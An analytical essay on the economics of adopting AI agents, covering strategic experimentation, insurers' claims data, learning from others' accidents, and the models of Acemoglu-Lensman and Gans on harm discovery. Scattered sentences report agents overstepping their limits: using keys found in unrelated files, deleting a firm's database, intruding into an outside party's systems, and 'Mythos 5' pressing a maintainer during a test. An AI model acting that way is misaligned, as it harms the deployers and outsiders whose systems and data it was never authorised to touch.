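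It is unclear how much of this the project caused. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood were already spreading in the 1980s, and the society issued monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published most of its findings. Training and drugs were also improving. The project's researchers, Frederick Cheney and colleagues, concluded in *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006) that the fall in the most serious claims seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors. Robert Lagasse questioned the reported fall in deaths in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002), which put the death rate at about one in 13,000.

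The files couldn't settle the question because they didn't record how many operations the claims came from. Deaths could have fallen as a share of claims because fewer patients died or because more patients claimed for minor injuries such as broken teeth. The project was good at finding out how patients were harmed, which doctors need to know to prevent it, but poor at measuring how often. Agent insurers would measure frequency better if they recorded use as well as losses, and they need to measure use for pricing anyway.

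They would also have to share the results, which cyber insurers avoided for a long time. An insurer with better data can pick better customers, so sharing that data with rivals seems to be against its interest. An exemption in American law lets insurers pool claims data, but major cyber insurers created a joint data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, after governments had begun requiring firms to report breaches. Its analysis went to members, so the knowledge stayed within the industry.

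Trout and colleagues expect agent insurers to have less reason to hoard data, because agents change so quickly that private data soon loses its value, and because a record of how often a model invents facts is of little use to a criminal. But if claims data is out of date within months, a shared database is also worth less, and insurers will be less willing to pay for one. Findings of the kind the anaesthesiologists published would stay useful for longer. An example for agents would be that they find and use keys left in unrelated files.

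Lawyers are another obstacle, because a frank report on an accident's causes may become evidence against the policyholder, whose legal bills and damages the insurer is paying. The blueprint acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. It therefore recommends that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and that insurers request a structured report before they settle a major claim.

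Lessons from claims may spread more easily through a standard. AIUC can use what it learns from confidential claims to add a requirement to AIUC-1, and firms that have never bought insurance can read and follow it. But those firms can't look at the claims to check whether the requirement prevents losses.

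## Why firms wait for others to try agents first

A firm that follows a published standard like AIUC-1 benefits from accidents that happened to other people. It can get a similar benefit by letting a rival try a new agent first and watching what happens, but nobody learns anything if every firm waits.

### Two firms and one untested agent

Suppose two firms are considering the same agent, which will be useful for two years before something better replaces it. The agent is equally likely to be safe for both firms or unsafe for both. A safe agent earns each firm using it 10 a year (in thousands of dollars, say). An unsafe agent earns nothing and causes an accident that costs the firm 12, after which the firm stops using it.

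- A firm that tries it now expects ½ × 20 − ½ × 12 = 4.
- A firm that waits while the other tries it, and hears the result, uses the agent in the second year only if it is safe. It expects ½ × 10 = 5.
- If both wait, a trial in the second year would be worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −1. Neither firm ever tries the agent, and both get 0.

| | Firm B tries now | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tries now | A gets 4, B gets 4 (total 8) | A gets 4, B gets 5 (total 9) |
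| Firm A waits | A gets 5, B gets 4 (total 9) | Both get 0 |

One trial gives the highest total, because a second trial in the same year adds 5 of expected profit but 6 of expected accident costs, and nobody learns anything new from it.

Each firm would like the other to run that one trial. If they can't agree on who goes first, game theory predicts that each will try with a probability q that makes the other indifferent between trying and waiting. Trying is worth 4 whatever the other firm does, and waiting is worth 5q, so q = 0.8. Both firms then try 64% of the time, exactly one does 32% of the time, and neither does 4% of the time. Each firm expects to earn 4, the same as if it could learn nothing from the other. If they could agree that only one would try, the other would learn from that trial and their expected total would rise from 8 to 9.

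A larger group loses more when no firm tries agents. With ten firms, one trial is worth 4 to the firm that runs it and 5 to each of the other nine, for a total of 49. But by the same reasoning, each firm tries with a probability of only about 16%, so there is a 17% chance that no one does.

If results stay secret, a firm gains nothing by waiting, so both firms try the agent and take the risk. The total is 8 again, and an unsafe agent causes two accidents instead of one. A firm can't easily keep its result secret, though, because a rival that sees it still using the agent in the second year can guess that the trial went well.

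The conclusions depend on how likely the agent is to be safe:

| Chance that the agent is safe | Best for the two firms together | What they do separately |
|---|---|---|
| Below 29% | No trial | No trial |
| 29% to 37.5% | One trial | No trial |
| 37.5% to 54.5% | One trial | Each hopes the other will go first |
| Above 54.5% | Both try at once | Both try at once |

Between 29% and 37.5%, neither firm runs a trial, even though one would be worthwhile. At one in three, for example, the firm that tried the agent would expect to lose 1.33, while the other would gain 3.33 from watching. Above 54.5%, firms have no reason to wait, because a year's lost profit is greater than the accident costs that waiting avoids.

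### What changes when trials take longer to settle the question

Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) set out the standard model, which extends a puzzle about a gambler choosing between two slot machines, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. In the model, many gamblers face the same choice and can see each other's results. Trying the unknown machine produces information for everyone, so each gambler is tempted to let the others risk their money on it.

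They also found an opposing force, which they called the encouragement effect. A firm that tries an agent this year may persuade others to try it next year, and can then learn from their results. Suppose a firm reports that its refund agent has handled 1,000 refunds correctly. If twenty others copy it, their experience may reveal a rare failure that the first firm would have taken years to discover alone. The prospect of learning from others gives the first firm a reason to start sooner, but it offsets only part of the temptation to wait.

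Encouragement plays no role in the two-firm example, where one trial settles everything, or in the main equilibrium of *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). In their model, a good technology pays off at unpredictable times and a bad one never does, so a single payoff proves that the technology is good. Until one arrives, everyone grows more pessimistic. The firms give up at the same level of pessimism as a firm with no rivals would, although continuing for longer would be in their joint interest. Keller and colleagues found too little experimentation in every equilibrium in which firms act only on their current beliefs about the technology. Firms can do better if they also respond to each other's past behaviour, for example by continuing their trials only while the others do their share.

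For agents, the right model depends on the kind of failure. If an agent deletes a database in its first week, one firm's trial may be enough to warn everyone. But ruling out a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks takes more runs without a failure than most firms could manage alone. The encouragement effect should be stronger for rare failures because early deployers and other firms need each other's experience equally.

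*Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) offers a more optimistic argument. In its model, firms divide their resources between exploring, which creates public knowledge, and exploiting what they already know for private benefit. Shared knowledge speeds up further discoveries, and the prospect of better technology later makes exploring more attractive now. Li finds that this feedback can substantially reduce free-riding. The argument seems most relevant to firms that develop their own tools around agents, since they can build on what others publish. A dental-software firm that only wants its bugs fixed has less reason to explore.

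Which firm goes first may depend partly on how the firms differ. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) modeled two firms with different abilities to explore the same risky option. The total amount of experimentation was the same in every equilibrium, but the expected time to get an answer varied. So the order in which firms try an agent can matter even if the total amount of testing doesn't change.

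### Farmers who watch their neighbours

Some of the best evidence that people learn from each other's trials comes from farming. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, used a nationally representative survey that followed more than 4,000 rural Indian households over three years around 1970, when high-yielding seeds were new. Farmers often did not know how to manage the seeds, such as how much fertiliser to use, and this discouraged planting. Farmers' profits from the seeds rose with their own experience and with their neighbours'. When deciding how much to plant, farmers did not fully consider what the rest of the village would learn, so they experimented less than would have been best for the village.

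Neighbours may act alike for reasons other than learning from each other, such as having the same weather. To isolate the effect of learning, Conley and Udry, in *Learning about a New Technology*, asked pineapple farmers in Ghana whom they talked to about farming. Farmers changed their practices towards those of contacts who had done well, even after the researchers accounted for how close the plots were.

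Other people's results are less useful when conditions differ. In a Kenyan trial by the BASIS Assets and Market Access Innovation Lab (2017), researchers randomly gave farmers information about new maize hybrids and small packets of seed. Farmers who received a packet were 10% more likely to buy and plant the seed in the next main season. Social networks had weaker effects in more varied villages, so the researchers recommended subsidising farmers' own trials where soils vary greatly between farms.

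In the two-firm example, suppose the rival's result carries over to the firm with probability r, and otherwise the agent has an independent even chance of being safe there. If the rival's trial succeeds, the agent is then safe for the firm with probability ½ + ½r. Waiting is worth 5.5r − 0.5 and trying is worth 4, so waiting is better only if r is above about 82%. At r = ½, waiting is worth only 2.25. Agents behave differently depending on their permissions and tools, so a rival's result may well carry over less than 82% of the time. If so, firms would be right to run their own trials, and they would repeat many of the same accidents.

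### Oil companies that waited until the last quarter

The clearest evidence of firms waiting for each other comes from offshore oil. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studied 2,255 leases that the American government sold off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979. A lease gave its owner five years to start exploring one tract of seabed. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only about half of the explored tracts were worth developing. Neighbouring tracts often shared the same geology, so companies could learn a good deal from a neighbour's well.

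A single owner of all the tracts in an area would drill a promising one, look at the result and move on to the next. A well takes about three months, so the owner would normally finish long before the leases expired. Rivals can easily spend the whole five-year lease waiting, each hoping that someone else will drill first. In the simplest version of Hendricks and Porter's model, two companies with typical leases each drill with a probability of about 5% per quarter, and there is a 15% chance that both wait until the last quarter.

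The drilling records were much more consistent with companies acting as rivals. After the initial preparations, drilling slowed until the end of the third year, rose slightly and then jumped just before the deadline. Companies never drilled 24.3% of the tracts, close to the 25% the model predicted, even though their winning bids on unexplored tracts had averaged $2.86 million. The tracts they drilled in the final year were noticeably worse than the earlier ones.

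Companies drill their most promising tracts first, which explains the early slowdown without free-riding. But it doesn't explain the rush at the end, which appeared in areas with few leases as well as those with many. As the leases aged, the amount a company had bid became less useful for predicting whether it would drill, and results from nearby wells became more useful. However, Hendricks and Porter found the response to neighbours' successes weaker than they expected, perhaps because news of a discovery took time to spread.

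The companies could have avoided the delay by drilling jointly, and the law mostly allowed it. They seldom did, partly because each interpreted the underground surveys differently and would have had to show its methods to a competitor it would face at the next auction. Firms considering a joint trial of an agent have a similar worry, since a useful trial might expose their internal processes and security weaknesses to a rival.

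Oil companies also had two advantages that firms considering agents lack. Everyone could see a drilling rig, and a successful well was hard to hide once its owner began developing the field. The lease also expired on a known date, which eventually forced a decision, whereas a firm can put off trying an agent indefinitely.

### Whether organisations learn from others' accidents

A firm that waits gains nothing from another's accident unless it acts on the lesson. In American spaceflight, the Air Force changed its launch procedures after watching NASA's failures, but NASA's centres tended to dismiss each other's lessons as irrelevant, according to an article in The Space Review. Acting on a lesson may also not be enough to prevent a repeat. According to another article in The Space Review, the launch industry inspected its rockets' wiring and developed new tools after a fault destroyed a Delta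 rocket in 1986, but the same kind of fault destroyed another rocket twelve years later.

A larger study, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), tried to measure this kind of learning using more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes. These main results concern an organisation's own failures, so they don't show that organisations learn nearly as much from a rival's.

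Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. As the whole industry accumulated miles, accident rates fell at airlines that flew many types of aircraft but not at those that flew few. The large national carriers accounted for most of the difference. They may have had better access to information about other airlines' accidents, and staff whose job was to study it.

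That result doesn't prove that the large airlines learned from others. The industry's total miles rise every year, so the measure also includes the effects of better aircraft and stricter regulation. Sometimes one airline doesn't apply another's lesson even when both fly the same rare aircraft. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector, a part of Concorde's landing gear. Investigators of the crash of an Air France Concorde in 2000 found that Air France had not made those changes.

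Within airlines, accidents with more varied causes were followed by larger improvements. One executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines. The airline didn't notice that everyone had been rushing to leave on time until it compared the two accidents. A later adopter might similarly learn more from several different kinds of agent accidents than from ten in which an agent deleted a database.

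The most direct test of learning from others is a study of 71 heart surgeons who performed over 6,500 operations with a new technique in ten years. SmartBrief's *Why we learn best when others fail* reports that the surgeons improved most after their own successes and their colleagues' failures, and found their own failures much harder to learn from. One possible reason is that people blame bad luck for their own mistakes but look for the real cause of other people's.

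Much of this research uses a statistical method with a serious flaw. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that the method finds learning from failure even in random data, such as a series of weighted coin tosses. The method predicts each result from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. Between two failures, every attempt succeeds until the last one, so failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. Once a failure occurs, the failure count rises and the risk appears to drop back, which looks like complacency followed by learning.

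In Bennett and Snyder's simulations, where nobody learned anything, the method produced statistically significant results close to half the time instead of the expected 5%. They then studied liver transplants with a method that avoids the problem and found little sign that surgeons learned from failures. The journal Strategy Science gave their paper its 2026 best paper award.

Bennett and Snyder list the rocket, airline and surgeon studies among those with a design similar to the one they criticise, but they did not rerun them. The rocket study's design is almost identical, so its results are now doubtful. The airline study is probably less vulnerable because it related accident rates to experience over the previous three years rather than to a running total. The evidence that farmers learn from others is therefore stronger than the evidence for any of these organisations.

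Lessons also fade. Haunschild and two other researchers found that organisations focus on safety after a serious error and then gradually return to other priorities, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). That focus probably fades even faster when a firm has only read about another firm's disaster.

### Reasons to go first

In the two-firm example, waiting is worth only 1 more than trying, so a fairly small advantage from going first would change the decision.

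The most obvious advantage of trying first is over competitors. Suppose a firm wins customers worth 4 from its rival if it uses a safe agent while the rival waits. Since the agent has an even chance of being safe, the firm that tries alone now expects 4 + 2 = 6 and the firm that waits expects 5 − 2 = 3. Trying is better whatever the rival does, so both firms try and each gets 4. A single trial would still give a higher total, 9 instead of 8, because the customers only move from one firm to the other. Strong competition can therefore cause too many trials, rather than the shortage that occurs under weak competition.

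Managers may overestimate this advantage. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 kinds of product and found that nearly half of the first companies to sell one had failed. The early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Earlier research had made pioneers look more successful, partly because it left out those that had disappeared. Adopting an agent isn't the same as inventing a product, but reports about agents are likely to have a similar bias. If 50 of 100 firms have a good experience with an agent and all 50 talk about it, but only 5 of the other 50 do, then 91% of the reports will be positive, and waiting will seem less worthwhile.

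Using an agent also builds skills that a firm can't get by watching others. Staff learn which tasks to hand over, which permissions to withhold and how to spot a bad answer. The Indian farmers' own experience raised their profits too, and the Kenyan seed packets worked by letting farmers see results in their own soil. Some of the skill in using agents goes out of date whenever a new model behaves differently, but the habit of keeping backups remains useful.

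Vendors have good reason to encourage firms to go first, because one satisfied customer helps them sell to many others. They often offer early customers a lower price or a say in which features come next, in return for feedback and permission to use the customer's name. In the example, a discount of slightly more than 1 would be enough. An early customer with particular needs, such as a hospital that wants every change to a patient's record held for approval, may value the say in features more than the discount.

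### What firms are doing with agents

Surveys suggest that the desire to go first outweighs the desire to wait when firms decide whether to use agents at all. In January 2025, the research firm Gartner polled 3,412 people at one of its online events. Nineteen percent said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% had invested cautiously, 8% had not invested, and 31% were waiting or unsure. That summer, 23% of respondents to McKinsey's annual survey said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. Over the following year, the share scaling agents rose at billion-dollar companies but not at smaller ones.

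Large companies may be ahead simply because they have more money and staff. But they also have less reason to wait, because they can use more of what they learn from a trial. Suppose one firm has ten departments that could all use the agent from the example. It can try the agent in one department and apply the result in the other nine, which makes the trial worth 49 to the firm. If the departments were ten separate firms, a trial would be worth only 4 to each. Hendricks and Porter likewise expected oil companies that held many leases in one area to have less reason to wait. Drilling started somewhat sooner where fewer companies held the leases, though the difference could have been chance.

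Firms seem far more hesitant to give agents authority than to deploy them. Most of the British financial firms in the Bank of England's survey had deployed agents, but very few gave them much autonomy or expected to let them trade soon. A bank can tell investors that it uses agents even if it doesn't let the agents trade, so it gets some of the competitive benefit without the greatest risk.

This pattern is consistent with free-riding but doesn't prove it. A bank with no rivals to watch might also refuse to let an agent trade, because one error could cost millions or breach its licence. To distinguish free-riding from ordinary caution, researchers would have to ask firms whether they are waiting for others' results, or track whether they give their agents more authority after a competitor publishes its results. Without such evidence, we can say only that competition has led most large firms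 to adopt agents but hasn't led many of them to hand over control.

### Paying the firm that goes first

Those who learn from a trial could pay for it. If the two firms in the example shared the costs and profits of one trial, each would get 4.5, more than the 4 each expects when they can't coordinate. When the chance of safety is one in three, the firm that waits could pay its rival 2 to run the trial, and both would gain.

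Such deals have to cover the cost of both obtaining results and sharing them. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) compares three arrangements: both firms pay to exchange information, a firm pays to observe its rival, or a firm pays to display its own actions and results. The third describes an early deployer that publishes a report on its agent's accident. The firm pays for engineers' time and takes on legal risk so that others can benefit, so such reports will probably be rare unless someone else compensates the firm.

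The vendor has a reason to fund early trials, since it gains from every later sale. But bad news hurts those sales, so it will pay more willingly for a success story than for an account of how its agent deleted a database. An industry association or a government has less to lose from bad news. It could pay for trials on condition that the firm publishes the result, good or bad, along with the agent's permissions and the amount of work it did.

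Paying every firm that tries the agent would be wasteful. In the original example, a subsidy of 1.5 per trial makes both firms try, so the total before counting the subsidy is 8, no higher than without the subsidy. Paying only one firm brings the total to 9. A government could choose which firm to pay by accepting the lowest bid. Where firms differ as much as Kenyan soils do, it would make sense to pay for trials in several settings, such as a hospital, a small retailer and a bank.

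The greatest danger is that a subsidy funds trials that harm outsiders. Suppose an accident also causes losses of 20 to the firm's customers and strangers. A trial by one of the two firms is now worth 9 − ½ × 20 = −1 overall. Yet a firm that doesn't have to compensate anyone still expects to gain 4, so it will go ahead without a subsidy. If a subsidy persuades both firms to try, the total falls to 8 − 20 = −12.

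If the firm must compensate its victims, however, it expects 4 − 10 = −6 from a trial. One other firm would pay at most 5 for the lesson, which doesn't cover the loss, so the trial rightly doesn't happen. If nine other firms would learn from it, they would gain 45 in total and could cover the loss by paying 0.67 each. Liability should therefore come first and the subsidy second, so that a trial goes ahead only when the lesson is worth more than the expected harm. This works only if victims can find out who harmed them and money can repair the harm.

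A sponsor can also restrict the trial, for example to copies of real data, reversible actions and customers who have agreed to take part. These limits protect people, but the trial then shows little about how the agent treats outsiders. Even a publicly funded trial can affect them, as when Mythos 5 pressed a maintainer during AISI's test.

The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem. It requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. A company remains liable for damage to third parties during the tests, but it avoids administrative fines if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. When the tests end, the authority writes a report on what it learned, but it can publish the report only if the company agrees. A company can therefore accept public help and withhold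 the lessons from its competitors.

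## Whether faster adoption is a good way to discover harms

A firm that waits for others to try an agent hopes to learn from their accidents. A government has a similar choice on a larger scale. It can encourage firms to adopt agents quickly so that any harms appear soon, or slow adoption until people understand the risks better.

Economists began to model this choice after a 2023 open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people discover a technology's harms and whether society can then stop using it.

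### If time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If that happens, some of the industries already using it can't switch back. In the paper's example, language models in secondary schools might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

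Let μ be the chance that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. It changes over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming at all. In their example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05 a year, which means an average wait of 20 years. After 20 quiet years, μ has fallen to 8.4%.

The amount of adoption doesn't appear in this equation, so people in the model learn just as fast even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and they defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

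An industry should switch to the new technology when

aN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − a)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which they improve. The new technology produces a units of output per unit of quality and, after a disaster, h units of damage. The chance that the industry can't switch back is η, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. (The paper writes δ for damage, but Gans uses that letter for something else.)

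The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the old technology's forgone output plus the continuing damage, minus the new technology's output.

A faster-improving technology makes getting stuck more costly, because its capacity for damage grows with its quality. A short delay, meanwhile, costs little compared with a long future of benefits. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half of the industries can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Putting those figures into the condition gives these shares of industries that should have switched:

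| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology is slightly ahead at first, because its extra output arrives sooner, and then falls well behind.

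This result holds only when the damage is larger than the technology's output. For smaller damages, adoption should be faster when the technology improves faster. The size of the delay also depends on how close 3.8% is to the 4% discount rate, which makes the damage term seven times as large as at 2.6%. The decades in the table therefore can't be used to decide how long a dental-software firm should wait before using an agent.

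The argument about firms is stronger. A firm that bears only part of the damage uses that smaller amount instead of h in the condition, so it switches too early. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a firm bears the square root of the damage, such as 2 units out of 4. After 30 years, 92% of industries would be using the slower-improving technology, although the best share is 29%.

The wrong industries may also adopt AI first. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then have a strong reason to adopt early.

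### If only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed one assumption and got nearly the opposite answer. In his model, from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), nobody discovers a harm unless people use the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely discovery becomes.

There are two periods, say years. Full adoption brings a benefit b each year. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and then it also does damage d each year, where d is greater than b. A planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone, chooses how much adoption to allow. The planner counts next year's results slightly less than this year's, multiplying them by a discount factor δ.

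Suppose first that adoption is reversible, meaning that society can stop using the technology next year. If the planner allows full adoption now, the expected result for the first year is b − μd. By the end of that year the planner knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, everyone stops and the second year is worth nothing. If it is safe, which has probability 1 − μ, the second year is worth b. The total is

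b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

and this is at least zero when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The draft of January 2024 prints the denominator as d − δb, which doesn't follow from the payoff it gives.)

If nobody could learn from the first year, the planner would adopt only when μ is at most b/d. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, that limit is 0.25. Learning raises it to 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At a 30% chance of harm, for example, society's expected loss is 0.2 in the first year and its expected gain is 0.63 in the second. The planner accepts the early loss because using the technology is the only way to find out whether it's safe.

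Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so that whatever society adopts this year it must keep next year. Finding out about a harm then helps only the part of the economy that hasn't adopted yet. With the same numbers, the planner allows full adoption only if the chance of harm is below about 15%. At 20% the best amount is about 69% of full adoption, at 25% it is half, and above about 29% it is none. (These figures come from maximising the payoff in the draft, since the printed formula for partial adoption doesn't match it either.)

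Gans compares this with "lab learning", where knowledge arrives without adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how the chance to learn changes first-year adoption, compared with no learning. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt even without learning.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
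| People learn in the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The case for faster adoption has limits, because a planner who is pessimistic enough won't adopt in any of the four cases. Lab learning doesn't change the decision to adopt when adoption is reversible, because using the technology this year teaches no one anything and doesn't commit them to keeping it.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, bases the case for a pause on learning about harms during it. Any proposed pause can be tested on that basis. If nobody can learn anything without using agents, a pause only postpones the problem.

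### Whether a small trial would do

Gans's model doesn't show that everyone should adopt at once, because it assumes that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to adoption, so a small trial teaches little. At a 30% chance of harm, half adoption is worth 0.125, compared with 0.43 for full adoption. But if a trial covering 5% of the economy revealed as much as full adoption, it would be worth 0.62, because it would do a twentieth of the damage.

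A small trial may be enough to reveal a common failure but not a rare one, and it can't show what happens when every hospital in a region relies on the same model.

Gans doesn't insist on full adoption either, and his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise accept that early use in a few industries might speed up learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, had raised this possibility as an objection to their model.

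A firm looking only at its own profits may reach a similar conclusion. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. Rapid progress makes full deployment less attractive because the firm may be stuck with an outdated system, but it makes pilots more valuable. If a pilot teaches the firm enough about its own operations, it does best to start one early and delay full deployment. Because the firm is trying to avoid obsolescence rather than harm to strangers, its pilot may be the right size for its own purposes but not test for those harms.

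### If nobody reports the accident

Gans assumes that the planner learns of a harm when it is discovered. With agents, the deployer or the vendor usually finds out first, and either may prefer not to disclose it. The following calculation, which is not in Gans's paper, adds that possibility to the model.

Let r be the probability that the planner hears about a harm that has occurred. Adoption is full and reversible, and the planner carries on unless a report arrives. There are now three possible second years:

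- The technology is safe, with probability 1 − μ, and the year is worth b.
- It is harmful and the planner hears about it, with probability μr. Everyone stops, and the year is worth nothing.
- It is harmful and the planner hears nothing, with probability μ(1 − r). Everyone carries on, and the year is worth b − d, which is a loss.

The total is

b − μd + δ[(1 − μ)b + μ(1 − r)(b − d)]

and the planner should adopt when

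μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δrb + δ(1 − r)d).

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9 as before:

| Chance that the planner hears of a harm | Highest chance of harm at which adoption is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 0% | 0.25 |

The formula is the same as Gans's when the chance that a harm is reported is 100%, and it gives the limit without learning when that chance is 0%. Halving the chance of a report removes more than half of the benefit of learning, because an unreported accident also leads people to continue with something harmful. If the chance of harm is 30%, fast adoption is worthwhile only if the planner would hear about a harm at least 47% of the time.

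A serious fault may cause many accidents, and one public report may be enough to reveal it. If 20 firms suffer the same accident and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming public, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. This helps expose common, recognisable failures such as deleted databases. The chance is lower if the firms stay silent for a shared reason, such as the terms of their contracts with the same vendor. The planner also has to believe a single report and recognise that it describes a general fault.

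The case for learning through use therefore depends on firms disclosing their accidents. If a government encourages rapid adoption but lets firms keep accidents secret, the accidents still do damage but produce little of the shared knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. Both wider use and the passage of time produce evidence. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after many people have used the technology for years.

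The firm in the model may know more than the regulator, but it also cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain more than society does if things go well. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants, and looks for a policy that performs acceptably even in the worst case.

The resulting policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap to match how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. The firm may expand more slowly without penalty.

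For example, a regulator might let a vendor's refund agent work unsupervised in up to 1,000 shops this quarter. The regulator would then raise the cap to 5,000 next quarter if the evidence is good, or keep it at 1,000 if the evidence is bad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including a tax, offers a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. Intuitively, if the firm expands up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the firm holds back, it must have a reason for caution, such as private test results or the hope of learning more before it commits. Since the firm is keener to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to slow the firm also justifies the delay for society.

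They also prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, this is the only policy that has the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. That matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give in later may behave differently now.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that evidence reaches the regulator whether or not the firm wants it to, but in practice a vendor that wants its cap raised has a reason to hide accidents. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

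With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote that in June 2026. Two months later, Anthropic discovered that its agent had intruded into an outside party's systems in January, so the absence of known harm in June was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Which harms anyone can undo

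"Reversible" can mean that people can stop using a technology or that they can undo its effects. Gans's model uses the first meaning, and the damage from the first year remains after society stops using the technology. A firm can switch off an agent in a minute and still be unable to take back an email it sent. A firm might also be able to restore every file its agent touched, but be unable to give the agent up because the staff who used to do the work have left.

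Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out what it takes to undo a single action exactly:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion meets only the first condition, because only Railway could restore the data, and the rental firms had to work without it in the meantime.

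Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents use. Most only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they placed 115 in the class whose effects are hardest to undo, which includes any tool meant to send content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 matched, and most of the others were rated harder to undo. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

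Even a successful restoration can cause harm. In one experiment, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. In another, undoing the creation of a database table deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have passed a check that compared only those two states.

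Research on agents has paid little attention to undoing their mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store and manage information, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a mistake. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment. But a deployer can often tell in advance what it will be unable to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether another action can reverse them or make up for them at a reasonable cost. It argues that the mix of these types of action in any task depends on the agent's tools, so a deployer can know the mix before the agent starts.

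The two meanings affect different parts of Gans's formula. If agents' actions are hard to undo, d is larger and the planner should be more cautious. If firms can't give agents up, the planner may learn about the harm too late to do much about it. Both problems are serious for an agent that pays suppliers and has replaced the accounts department, but minor for one that drafts replies for a person to approve.

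### Reducing the damage instead

Governments and vendors can also make accidents less harmful, for example by delaying deletions or investing in cybersecurity. Gans found that this can reduce the value of learning through use.

With a 20% chance of harm and the earlier numbers, learning is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.54, because it lets society avoid a second year of harmful use. If better safeguards cut the damage from 4 to 2, learning is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.18. The safeguards make adoption more attractive overall by raising the expected first-year result from 0.2 to 0.6, but the two policies are substitutes in the sense that safeguards leave less reason to hurry adoption for the sake of learning.

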